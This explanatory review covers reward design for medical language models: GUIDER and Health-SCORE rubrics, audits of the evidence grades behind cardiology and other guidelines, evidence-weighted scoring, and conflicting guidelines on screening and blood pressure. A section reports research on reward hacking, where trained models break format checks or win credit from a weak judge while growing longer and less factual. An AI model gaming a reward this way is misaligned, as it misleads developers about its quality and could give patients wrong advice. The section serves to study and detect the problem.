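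### What GUIDER improved

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B in several ways and tested it on MedGUIDE, the multiple-choice benchmark built from cancer guidelines. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, with more weight on questions that have more options. For adherence, GPT-5.4 judged how well the model's flow followed the guideline's path. The last column shows scores on AMEGA, the benchmark of open-ended questions, which they did not use for training.

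| Training | Accuracy | Adherence | AMEGA (out of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 | 17.2 |
| Imitate answers | 78.0 | 53.1 | 20.3 |
| Imitate answers, then reward answers | 80.1 | 54.5 | 20.5 |
| Imitate answers and flows | 64.0 | 71.3 | 18.8 |
| Imitate answers and flows, then reward both | 68.2 | 71.6 | 19.1 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 | 22.3 |

Adding flows to the imitation stage raised adherence from 53.1 to 71.3 but cut accuracy from 78.0 to 64.0, so a developer who looked only at adherence would have seen only an improvement. Bhatt and Zitnik conclude that following a guideline's steps and reaching its answer are separate goals, and GUIDER did best on both.

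It is less clear how much of this comes from the new reward. GUIDER keeps training the model to imitate reference flows while it rewards the policy, and no reported run keeps this imitation training but removes the reward for flows. Using several candidate flows seems to help, since accuracy was 77.1 and adherence 70.2 with one candidate instead of four.

The improvement also carried over unevenly to other guidelines. On MedGUIDE, GUIDER beat the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, which had an accuracy of 70.0. But on RealMedQA, which compares responses with recommendations from NICE in England, GUIDER scored 1.9 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

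GPT-5.6 Sol earned only 19.1 points on AMEGA here, while Fast and colleagues gave GPT-4, a far older model, 41.9 in 2024. The prompts, answer length or judging probably differed, so these scores are useful only for comparing models within the same experiment.

### Where the correct answers come from

The terms for following the guideline and for being right in GUIDER's formula both measure agreement with guidelines, because the second term, R_ans, only checks answers against a key that comes from guidelines. Some of GUIDER's training questions come from MedGUIDE, which takes its correct options from guideline decision trees. The rest come from a collection that other researchers derived from the guidelines of several health organizations.

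The accuracy score of 82.5 measures agreement with the guideline's final recommendation, and the adherence score of 73.5 measures agreement with the steps leading to it. The reward doesn't account for the certainty of the evidence or for patient outcomes. MedGUIDE's cases are invented, so there are no patients to follow up. Li and colleagues also note that the underlying cancer pathways offer broad strategies instead of advice for individual patients.

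If a pathway is out of date, GUIDER still gives 1 point for choosing its treatment and up to 0.2 more for reciting its reasons. A developer could reduce the reward when the evidence is weak, but neither GUIDER nor MedGuideX does this.

Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge much of this. They name fluent but incorrect or outdated recommendations as the main risk of their method, and they say that clinicians must assess its safety separately. LungCURE, a lung cancer benchmark that Lu and colleagues used, avoids depending directly on a guideline by using clinicians' decisions as the answer key, but that key doesn't show whether the decisions worked.

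### Health-SCORE and the "latest guidelines"

Open-ended questions rarely have a single correct answer, so developers often base the reward on a rubric. Writing a separate rubric for every case, as in HealthBench, is expensive. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, January 2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria and condensed them into 29 general ones that developers can reuse. For each conversation, a language model selects the relevant criteria, 11.5 on average, and a judge model checks the answer against them.

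The reward is the number of desirable criteria the answer meets minus the number of undesirable ones, divided by the total number of criteria selected. An answer that met six desirable criteria and one undesirable one, out of ten selected, would earn 0.5. All the criteria count equally, so agreeing with current guidelines earns no more than formatting a clinical note properly.

Two of the 29 criteria mention guidelines. One requires a correct diagnosis based on the latest guidelines and evidence, and the other requires a response that agrees with the latest guidelines on the condition. The judge receives the criterion, the conversation and the response, but Yang and colleagues do not describe giving it any guideline to consult, so it apparently has to recall what the latest guideline recommends. That is hard to do reliably, since every model that Tan and colleagues tested failed to name the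 source of a recommendation more than two-thirds of the time. A judge could easily reward advice that a newer guideline has withdrawn.

Condensing the criteria can also remove the conditions under which they make sense. One of the 29 criteria is that the answer should provide a combination therapy. This was presumably right for the patients in the original conversations, but many other patients need only one drug. The selection step has to leave this criterion out for those patients, and its choices agreed with the human-written criteria 83 percent of the time.

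Still, the method worked well on the main test, which used the clinicians' original criteria. Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 after training with Health-SCORE, compared with 0.321 when GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and 0.278 with a generic instruction to be helpful. Its final answers also became shorter, averaging 364 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 683.

In one example, a user asked for a clinical note about a child with an ear infection. The untrained Qwen3-32B added examination findings the user had never mentioned, such as a bulging eardrum, while the trained version kept to the facts. That improves the note, but Yang and colleagues report results for broad qualities such as accuracy and completeness, not for the two guideline criteria. The study therefore does not show that the trained model follows current guidelines more closely.

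### Reward hacking on medical questions

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what it was supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) tried to prevent two simple forms of it. They trained small models to answer medical exam questions, with a reward for the correct option. The models were supposed to reason between special markers and then answer, but some put the answer straight into the reasoning section or wrote their reasoning outside it. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward for each of these.

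The penalties helped one model more than the other:

| Model and test questions | Violations without penalties | Violations with penalties | Accuracy without penalties | Accuracy with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam | 23% | 5% | 34% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, different source | 45% | 20% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same exam | 11% | 6% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, different source | 32% | 36% | 20% | 15% |

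These results are uncertain because each test had only 200 questions and the researchers trained on only 1,000. They also counted violations with the same kind of automatic checks that set the penalties, so a model that learned to evade the checks would appear to have improved. The experiment also concerns format, and a model can lay out its reasoning correctly but still recommend the wrong drug.

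Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues ran a larger study on the content of answers, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and ran a parallel experiment on science questions. One judge model scored the answers against the rubrics to supply the reward. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

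Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated what share of these, by rubric weight, all three panel members rejected. They did this for a weak judge and a strong one:

| Medical training | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | 82.9% | 92.1% |
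| New credits that the whole panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Score on HealthBench | Peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450 | Still rising at the end, at 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training. The HealthBench result matters because clinicians wrote its criteria and the researchers did not train on them. Using larger models did not solve the problem. The share of rejected credits also rose by about 25 percentage points in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

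Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the medical and science runs into three groups. In 36 percent of cases, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it gave credit for something the answer didn't state, and in 29 percent it accepted something related but less precise, as GPT-4o did with the melanoma drug on CPGBench. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often.

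They also found a warning sign that doesn't need a panel. The trained model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubric asks for the right things.

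### Hacking a rubric that the judge applies correctly

The second problem that Mahmoud and colleagues found remained even with a better judge. They asked the panel of three judges to compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it did not.

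After training, completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. The rubrics' weighting may explain these changes. About 90 percent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 percent to checking that its claims were true or that it avoided something undesirable. Training raised the share of content criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share of criteria met for truth and avoiding undesirable content fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent.

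This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not train a model on a rebalanced rubric to see whether the problem went away. They also ran each configuration only once. But HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76 percent of its weight on things a response should include, and the panel's preferences there followed the same pattern. The rising HealthBench score under the strong judge is therefore weaker evidence of better advice than it appears.

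Health-SCORE shows that answers need not get longer, because one of its criteria penalizes unnecessary length. But Yang and colleagues warn that short answers can exploit a rubric in other ways, such as by using stock phrases that the judge scores highly.

A rubric built from guidelines could easily have the same weakness as Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, which were not built specifically from guidelines. Guidelines contain many recommendations to do something, and an evaluator can turn each one into a point. If the rubric doesn't deduct points for unnecessary tests and drugs, a model can score well by recommending everything that might apply. The patient would then get too much care, even if each recommendation came from a sound guideline.

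### Measuring concordance against patient benefit

Over-optimization occurs when further training raises a proxy measure while the outcome it stands for gets worse. To detect it, researchers need to measure both at several points during training. Mahmoud and colleagues did this for rubric scores, but their second measure was based on judgments by other language models. For guideline concordance, the second measure would have to be patient benefit, and no known experiment has tracked both during training.

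In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a liver cancer model called HCC-STAR on about 28,000 cases from a US cancer registry that records how long patients lived. One part of the reward is for ranking treatments consistently with guidelines, and another is for estimating survival. The model is therefore rewarded for predicting patient outcomes, but not for recommending treatments that help people live longer.

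Cui and colleagues then estimated how long patients in 12 Chinese hospitals would have survived under different treatment advice. The estimated median survival was 51 months if patients followed HCC-STAR, compared with 29 and 32 months under two established guideline systems. When a patient had not received the recommended treatment, the researchers substituted the survival of a randomly chosen patient who had.

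That method can make a treatment look much better than it is. Surgeons usually operate on patients with smaller tumours and healthier livers, who would tend to live longer anyway. If a model recommends surgery for a sicker patient, the calculation gives that patient the survival time of a healthier one. The researchers also excluded deaths around the time of surgery from their survival analyses, which would further favour any system that recommends operations more often. They say the estimates can suggest hypotheses but are not evidence of cause and effect.

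Even a sound estimate of this kind would compare only the finished model with guidelines, so it would not show whether further training on concordance had made the model's advice better or worse for patients. Researchers could study that without putting patients at risk. They could train a model to agree with guidelines from, say, 2015, save copies as its concordance rises, and check each copy's advice against randomized trials that reported later. If the later copies agreed more with the old guidelines but less with the new trials, that would be direct evidence of over-optimization.

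## Audits of the evidence behind guideline recommendations

MedGuideX and GUIDER ignore the grade of evidence, which matters more if many recommendations rest on weak evidence. Researchers in several specialties have counted how many do. In US and European heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024, about one in seven recommendations had the top grade of evidence, and almost half had the lowest.

### How an audit works

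Most guidelines print a grade next to each recommendation, so an audit mainly involves copying and counting the grades. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019), in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*, audited the current heart guidelines of the ACC/AHA and the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). One reviewer recorded the class and level of evidence of every recommendation, and a second checked the record. The team left out short updates and documents that don't grade their evidence, then calculated the share of recommendations at each level.

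Counting recommendations by grade takes almost no judgment, so the counts are easy to reproduce. But the auditors take each panel's grades on trust. Fanaroff and colleagues did not reread the trials to check whether Level A recommendations deserved that grade, and they note that panels' standards for Level A may have changed over the years.

An audit also counts every recommendation once, even though advice on blood pressure drugs may apply to millions of people and advice on a rare heart defect to a few thousand. The result is the share of recommendations with good evidence, which may differ from the share of patients whose treatment has good evidence. Benchmarks such as CPGBench count recommendations the same way.

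Panels use Level C, the lowest evidence grade in heart guidelines, for small or flawed studies as well as expert opinion, though auditors tend to describe it as expert opinion. In *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines*, Yao, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) separated the two in 12 ACC/AHA guidelines. Of the 504 recommendations with low-quality evidence, 200 rested on expert opinion and 304 on at least some research.

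### Cardiology since 2009

Tricoci, Allen and colleagues (2009), in *Scientific evidence underlying the ACC/AHA clinical practice guidelines*, examined the 16 then-current ACC/AHA guidelines that reported levels of evidence. Of 2,711 recommendations, 314 (12 percent) were Level A and 1,246 (46 percent) were Level C. Among the 1,305 strong (Class I) recommendations, only 245 (19 percent) were Level A.

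Ten years later, Fanaroff and colleagues found that 8.5 percent of ACC/AHA recommendations and 14.2 percent of ESC recommendations were Level A. In the 16 ACC/AHA guidelines they compared with previous editions, the median share of Level A recommendations had fallen from 11.7 to 9.0 percent. The share of Level C had also fallen, from 51.9 to 36.7 percent, while Level B had grown. This apparent improvement from Level C to Level B probably owes more to large observational studies than to new trials. Since 2015, ACC/AHA panels have stated whether Level B evidence comes from randomized trials, and it did for only 144 of 543 recommendations.

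*Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count. It covers 76 ESC and ACC/AHA guidelines from 2013 to 2024, including some that newer editions have replaced. Of 10,923 recommendations, 14.1 percent were Level A, 40.0 percent Level B and 46.0 percent Level C, with no clear trend over the period. The Level A share is higher than the 8.5 percent that Fanaroff and colleagues found for the ACC/AHA because about two-thirds of the recommendations in the newer audit are European, and ESC panels were already awarding Level A more often. The difference therefore does not show a rise over time.

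The share of Level A recommendations can stay flat even when researchers run useful trials. A trial may settle one question and raise several others, so the next edition gains one Level A recommendation and several weaker ones. Tricoci and colleagues found that guidelines had grown by 48 percent between their first and current versions. But this growth is only part of the explanation, because the number of Level A recommendations also barely rose. In the 16 ACC/AHA guidelines that Fanaroff and colleagues compared, the median was 10.5 in the earlier edition and 11.5 in the later one.

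The grade also depends on which society awards it. On 17 topics that both societies cover, 13.3 percent of ESC recommendations were Level A, compared with 7.5 percent of ACC/AHA recommendations. Fanaroff and colleagues say that the two societies draw on similar evidence, so they suspect that panels interpret it differently or hesitate to give the top grade to trials from other parts of the world. ESC also documents its work less thoroughly. Gomes and colleagues gave each guideline a score out of 56 for how rigorously its panel had worked. ESC guidelines averaged 24, and ACC/AHA guidelines averaged 36. Of the 47 ESC guidelines, 45 did not report a systematic search for evidence. A low score makes a guideline's grades harder to check, though Gomes and colleagues point out that it does not mean the advice is bad.

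### Other specialties

*Levels of Evidence Supporting Recommendations in Gastroenterology* (Saito, Yu and colleagues, 2024) counted 2,609 recommendations on digestive and liver disease that US societies had graded with GRADE. Only 327 (13 percent) had high-certainty evidence, and that share had declined since 2009. The paper reports that 37 percent had moderate-certainty evidence, but the shares for the four certainty levels would then add up to 107 percent. Its separate figures for strong and conditional recommendations imply that the correct share is about 31 percent.

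The evidence behind cancer guidelines is stronger. Yao and colleagues found high-quality evidence behind 258 of 1,094 recommendations (24 percent) in 69 guidelines from the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO).

The evidence behind surgical guidelines is weaker. In *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Valderrama, Gochi and colleagues (2026) found Level A evidence for 52 of 714 recommendations on heart and chest surgery. Half of the 24 guidelines had no recommendations with Level A evidence. Surgical trials are often small and hard to blind, and researchers struggle to assess each surgeon's skill. The true share of recommendations with Level A evidence is probably lower, because Valderrama and colleagues excluded seven guidelines that relied entirely on expert opinion.

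| Guidelines | Recommendations | Top grade | Middle grade | Lowest grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC/AHA, current in 2008 | 2,711 | 12% | 42% | 46% |
| ACC/AHA, 2008–2018 | 2,930 | 8% | 50% | 42% |
| ESC, current in 2019 | 3,399 | 14% | 31% | 55% |
| ESC and ACC/AHA, 2013–2024 | 10,923 | 14% | 40% | 46% |
| Gastroenterology, 2009–2023 | 2,609 | 13% | 31% | 57% |
| Oncology (ASCO), 2012–2021 | 1,094 | 24% | 39% | 37% |
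| Heart and chest surgery, 2006–2025 | 714 | 7% | 46% | 47% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, since the specialties use different grading systems. (For gastroenterology, the last column combines low and very low certainty.)

Infectious disease guidelines don't fit the table because many of their grading systems put expert opinion and weak studies in the same category. Nagavci, Schwingshackl and colleagues (2024) looked at 66 guidelines in *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* and found that 32 allowed expert opinion as a basis for recommendations. In those 32, about 30 percent of recommendations rested on expert opinion or on a category that includes it.

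The panels that allowed opinion issued an average of 49 recommendations per guideline, compared with 19 for panels that did not report using it. Only 19 percent of the panels that allowed opinion reported checking their studies for bias, compared with 78 percent of the others. A benchmark that turns every recommendation into a test question will therefore contain more questions from the less rigorous guidelines.

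### Strong recommendations on weak evidence

Low evidence grades matter more because panels often don't word their advice to match them. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) covers 456 graded recommendations that the World Health Organization (WHO) issued between 2007 and 2012. Of these, 289 were strong, and 160 of those (55 percent) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

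GRADE's developers discourage this. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* gives the reasoning: a panel that is unsure how large the benefits and harms are can rarely be confident that one outweighs the other. But the developers recognize five situations in which a strong recommendation may still make sense. Yao and colleagues describe them, as do Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, who give these examples:

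| Situation | Example of a strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| The illness threatens life, and weak evidence suggests that a treatment helps | Give the antiviral drug oseltamivir for avian flu |
| The benefit is uncertain, but the harm is well established | Do not give azathioprine with prednisone for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs |
| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | Treat a lymphoma linked to the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* with antibiotics before radiotherapy or surgery |
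| Two options do work equally well, and one may be riskier or costlier | Avoid newer anticoagulants such as rivaroxaban in pregnancy, because they may harm the fetus |
| A treatment might cause catastrophic harm | Do not give testosterone to men with prostate cancer, because it may help the cancer spread |

Rapid antibiotics for sepsis belong in the first row. Three groups of auditors have checked how many other strong recommendations fit one of the five rows.

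| Guidelines | Strong recommendations | With low or very low certainty | Of those, fit one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2007–2012 | 289 | 160 (55%) | 25 (16%) |
| ACC/AHA, 2013–2021 | 715 | 232 (32%) | 26 (11%) |
| ASCO, 2012–2021 | 531 | 122 (23%) | 40 (33%) |
| Irish national guidelines, 2019–2022 | 151 | 96 (64%), including 18 with no studies | About 7 in 10 of the 78 with studies |

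The Irish result differs partly because half of those guidelines deal with emergencies, where the first situation often applies. But none of the Irish panels mentioned the five situations, so Chong and colleagues had to work out which one might apply, as would any reader of the guidelines.

A recommendation can fall outside the five situations and still be good advice. For example, one recommendation that Yao and colleagues class as inappropriate is that doctors should calculate a patient's individual risks before a heart valve procedure and discuss them with the patient. This is close to what guideline methodologists call a good practice statement, advice so plainly sensible that grading the evidence for it adds little. Yao and colleagues had no separate category for such statements, so their figures probably overstate the problem.

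In *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence* (2016), Alexander, Brito and colleagues sorted 160 strong WHO recommendations that had been rated as based on low-quality evidence. Of these, 29 were good practice statements, 33 had better evidence than the panel had credited, and 73 should have been conditional. Those 73 made up about a quarter of all the strong recommendations in the guidelines, and they would have misled a grader who takes "strong" to mean that nearly every informed patient would agree.

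Chong and colleagues mention several reasons panels choose the stronger wording: fear that clinicians will ignore conditional advice, pressure to meet the needs of health ministries, and panel members' own confidence in a treatment whose evidence they have rated as poor. Yao and colleagues found that panels writing ACC/AHA guidelines made 58 percent of their recommendations strong when they had only expert opinion, but 38 percent when they had low-quality studies. Members' confidence in the treatment may explain this odd result, since having even weak studies may make a panel more aware of what it doesn't know.

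### Why low certainty does not mean wrong

A poorly studied treatment may work very well, so an audit cannot show how many of the Level C recommendations are mistaken. Finding that out requires trials of the practices.

Some recommendations will never be tested in a trial. Gomes and colleagues give the example of looking for reversible causes in every patient with a ventricular arrhythmia, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Few doctors would agree to leave a treatable cause undetected in half of their patients for a trial. In other cases a trial would be possible but hardly worth the money. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* cites the WHO's strong recommendation to invest in rural infrastructure so that health workers and their families can live decently.

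A low grade can also reflect how the panel used the evidence. The ESC's 2024 guideline on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, recommends a stroke-risk score at Level C. Gomes and colleagues think that an analysis of nationwide patient records could have justified Level B or higher. They suggest that panels ask researchers for such analyses while writing their guidelines.

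These replies are most convincing for advice that is cheap, safe or urgent. They are much less convincing for an expensive operation or a drug that patients take for decades, where a trial is often feasible and a mistake could harm many people. The audits don't separate these cases, so they don't show how much of Level C is common sense and how much is untested treatment.

### Proposals to build evidence into the score

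Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, want rewards to take the quality of evidence into account. They criticize HealthBench for relying on clinicians' opinions, which could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into a model. They would instead tie rewards to guidelines that draw on systematic reviews, carry GRADE ratings and are under version control, so that a developer always knows which edition a reward came from. Their roadmap has four main parts:

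- **Rubric-to-guideline links** connect each criterion to the recommendation behind it.
- **Evidence-weighted scoring** gives more credit for recommendations with better evidence.
- **Contextual override** lets circumstances take precedence over the guideline, for example when a clinic cannot obtain the recommended drug.
- **Delayed outcome feedback** brings in what happened to patients once that is known.

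The first part might change less than it seems to, because most of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional already have support in guidelines. Links would mostly make this existing dependence visible. They would also leave gaps, since Kaul and Khurshid found 67 criteria on points that the relevant guideline did not address, and another nine where evidence or consensus was lacking, according to the guideline. Of the four parts, only outcome feedback would test whether the guidelines themselves are right, and it is the hardest to obtain.

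Med Evidence Bench already has some of the necessary data, because its source records can include the certainty of the evidence. Zhao and colleagues also sort their sources into three tiers: current guidelines, then consensus statements, then textbooks. But the tiers rank documents rather than individual recommendations, so a recommendation that rests on expert opinion still counts as top-tier if it appears in a current national guideline. Zhao and colleagues say that the tiers are not a validated grading system.

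Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, go further and have an AI agent imitate a GRADE review. They started with one US guideline on lung cancer and collected the papers it cites, the papers those cite, and one more step back. For each test question, the agent works through these stages:

1. It defines the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter.
2. It searches the collection for guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then randomized trials, and finally observational studies.
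3. If it finds too little, it broadens the search, for example to similar patients.
4. It summarizes the evidence and notes how certain it is.
5. It turns the summary into criteria that an answer must, should or could ideally meet, along with errors that lose points.

The resulting benchmark has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. An answer's score is the weight of the criteria it meets minus its penalties, divided by the total weight available. Any critical error reduces the score to zero. Judge models agreed with five senior clinicians on 90 percent of the criteria.

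The certainty of the evidence influences which criteria the agent writes, but it is not part of the scoring formula. A "must-have" criterion counts the same whether it comes from three large trials or from a panel's opinion. The agent also consults guidelines before trials. The collection contains only papers that the guideline could have cited, so the agent will not find a later trial that contradicts the guideline.

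GAPS does test models on decisions where the evidence is incomplete or conflicting. GPT-5, the best of five models from 2025, scored 0.45 on these, compared with 0.68 on decisions that the evidence fully supported. The lower score comes from only seven questions, and it is harder to interpret because weak evidence also makes the answer key less certain.

### A worked example of evidence weighting

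We can apply Mutisya and colleagues' idea to the audit by Gomes and colleagues. Suppose a benchmark has 100 recommendations with the same mix of grades as the heart guidelines from 2013 to 2024. The weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 below are only illustrative.

| Level | Recommendations | Share of points with equal weights | Weight | Weighted points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
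| A | 14 | 14% | 1 | 14.0 | 36% |
| B | 40 | 40% | 0.5 | 20.0 | 52% |
| C | 46 | 46% | 0.1 | 4.6 | 12% |
| Total | 100 | 100% | | 38.6 | 100% |

Weighting can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose one follows every Level A and B recommendation but no Level C ones, and another follows every Level B and C recommendation but no Level A ones. With equal weights, the first scores 54 percent and the second 86 percent. With the illustrative weights, the first scores 88 percent and the second 64 percent.

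The same weights may have no effect in training. GRPO scales rewards within each group of answers, so a weight that applies to the whole case cancels out. If a case tests a single Level C recommendation, an answer that follows it gets the same advantage whether it earns 1 point or 0.1. The weights take effect only when one rubric mixes recommendations with different grades, or when the developer changes the procedure, for instance by using fewer Level C cases.

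For now, it is also safer for a developer to copy evidence grades from the guideline than to let a judge model supply them. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open models to grade the evidence for clinical claims, and they did no better than chance. The test was hard, because 96 percent of the graded claims came from a database of trial reports and were graded by an automated ranking of the trials against one another. None of the models had more than 70 billion parameters, so leading systems may do better.

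### What down-weighting loses

The weights in the example measure only how certain the evidence is, not how important the recommendation is. A model would earn little for recommending rapid antibiotics for sepsis, even though leaving them out could kill the patient. Warnings against harmful practices would also get less weight. Valderrama and colleagues found that only 5 of the 44 such recommendations in heart and chest surgery had Level A evidence.

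The loss would also fall unevenly across medicine. Fanaroff, Fudim and colleagues (2020), in *Levels of evidence supporting drug, device, and other recommendations*, sorted 2,934 ACC/AHA recommendations by topic:

| Topic | Share at Level A |
|---|---|
| Lifestyle and counseling | 25.9% |
| Drugs | 14.7% |
| Therapeutic procedures short of surgery | 6.0% |
| Devices | 5.5% |
| Surgery | 2.6% |

A model trained on rewards weighted by strength of evidence would learn more from advice about drugs and diet than about operations, largely because drugs and diets are easier to test. It would also learn less about diseases that attract little research money. This is a problem for Mutisya and colleagues, who also complain that HealthBench covers neglected tropical diseases too thinly. If those diseases have few large trials, evidence weighting would further reduce their influence on the model.

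Weighting by certainty can also penalize a model too heavily for departing from well-supported recommendations. With warfarin, for example, a weight of 1 would give a model the largest penalty for respecting a patient's reasonable refusal.

One way around these problems is to score the strength of the evidence separately from the quality of the answer, as AskTrip, a service that answers clinical questions, does. In an example from Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026), someone asks whether an ointment with 10 percent salicylic acid is the same as ordinary petroleum jelly. There is almost no direct evidence, so the evidence score is 1. The answer still explains the chemical difference correctly and states that nobody has compared the two, so it scores 3 for quality, a difference that a single weighted score would hide.

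A reward has to be one number, but a rubric could use a recommendation's grade to set what an answer must contain instead of how many points it can earn. For sepsis, the rubric could still require immediate antibiotics. For a conditional recommendation with very low certainty, it could accept either choice, provided the answer explains to the patient how little is known.

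## Comparisons of guidelines that disagree with each other

Grades of evidence show how well one body has supported its advice, but another body may give different advice. In February 2026, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) disagreed about whether every American newborn should get a hepatitis B vaccine. An AI model's answer that matched one schedule could therefore be marked wrong under the other. Several research teams have measured how often guidelines differ, and the causes range from gaps in the evidence to politics.

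### Counting agreement

Researchers can measure agreement by picking one guideline as a reference and checking which of its recommendations have a match in the others. *Concordance of recommendations across clinical practice guidelines for the management of hypertension* did this for six guidelines from Southeast Asia, using the 2017 US guideline and the 2018 European one as references. The researchers found concordance on 33 of 55 US recommendations (60 percent) and 32 of 49 European ones (65 percent). Both references now have newer editions, so the exact rates are out of date.

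Those totals leave out six recommendations that none of the Southeast Asian guidelines covered well enough to compare. Such gaps also affect the scoring of AI advice, because a grader who uses a guideline as the answer key gives no credit for recommending a treatment the guideline doesn't mention, even if no panel has advised against that treatment.

Comparisons of US and European heart guidelines often count how many recommendations received each grade instead of matching individual recommendations. *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines* covers 40 European and 54 US recommendations on heart CT scans. The European panels made 45 percent of theirs Class I (strong) and the US panels 33 percent, but the overall distribution of classes did not differ significantly. Similar distributions don't show that the panels agree about when to scan.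 If one panel strongly recommended a scan for chest pain and advised against it before surgery, and the other did the reverse, their totals would be identical.

An earlier comparison, *The current landscape of imaging recommendations in cardiovascular clinical guidelines*, found a clearer difference between US and European guidelines. Of the US recommendations on heart MRI, 17 percent advised against using it, compared with 2.7 percent of the European ones. Even this may only mean that US panels more often write down what doctors should not do.

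Panels can also agree on a treatment but grade it differently. *Heart Failure Management in 2023* attributes such differences to how each society defines its categories and how its panel applies them. Suppose one good randomized trial supports a drug and a high-quality patient registry confirms the result. This evidence can be Level A under the ACC/AHA definition, but it would be Level B under the European definition, which requires several trials or a pooled analysis for Level A. A reward that gives more weight to better evidence would then depend on which society graded the evidence.

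### Mammograms: deaths prevented and false alarms

Breast screening is a long-running example of bodies that look at much the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Their advice for women at ordinary risk is:

| Body | Advice |
|---|---|
| US Preventive Services Task Force (2024) | Every two years from 40 to 74 |
| American Cancer Society (2015) | Every year from 45 to 54, then every two years or every year; yearly scans are optional from 40 to 44 |
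| American College of Radiology | Every year from 40 |
| National Health Service (NHS) in England | Every three years from 50 until the 71st birthday |

The main screening trials are decades old and did not directly compare deaths under yearly and two-yearly scans, so the bodies rely on observational studies and models to choose an interval. Modelling for the Task Force's 2024 recommendation estimated that scans every two years from 40 to 74 would prevent about 8.2 breast cancer deaths per 1,000 women over their lifetimes, compared with 6.7 if screening began at 50. Starting at 40 would also lead to about 1,400 false alarms among those 1,000 women.

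No trial can settle how many false alarms are worth one prevented death. A panel will want more scans if it cares mainly about deaths, and fewer if it gives more weight to anxiety and unnecessary biopsies. Panels can also disagree because of cost, which the committee that advises the NHS on screening considers and the Task Force doesn't.

Panel membership may also affect what a guideline recommends. Norris and colleagues compared 12 mammography guidelines in 2012. On panels that recommended routine screening for women in their forties, 38 percent of the physicians worked in primary care, compared with 90 percent on panels that did not. Radiologists earn money from scans, but they also see the cancers that scans catch early, so this comparison cannot separate financial interest from professional experience. With only 12 guidelines, it also cannot show that different members would have given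 different advice.

### Blood pressure: how far to extend the trials

The disagreement about blood pressure is narrower. The US and European panels both recommend drugs for readings of 140/90 or above, and for readings from 130/80 in many patients at high risk, such as those who already have heart disease. They differ mainly about people at low risk whose readings are between those two levels.

Guidelines disagree on whether to prescribe a drug to a healthy 50-year-old whose blood pressure is still 134/84 after six months of better diet and more exercise. The 2025 ACC/AHA guideline recommends starting one. The European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline recommends continuing with diet and exercise unless the patient's risk is higher. In England, NICE doesn't advise drugs until a clinic reading reaches 140/90. A model that advised this patient to wait would be marked correct under the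 NICE or European guideline but wrong under the ACC/AHA one.

This split comes mostly from how far each panel is willing to extrapolate from the trials. Most trials of blood pressure drugs enrolled people at higher risk, because healthy people would have to be followed for a very long time before enough of them had heart attacks or strokes. The US panel puts more weight on the damage that mildly raised pressure can do over decades. The European panel wants a higher near-term risk before it exposes someone to a daily drug and its side effects.

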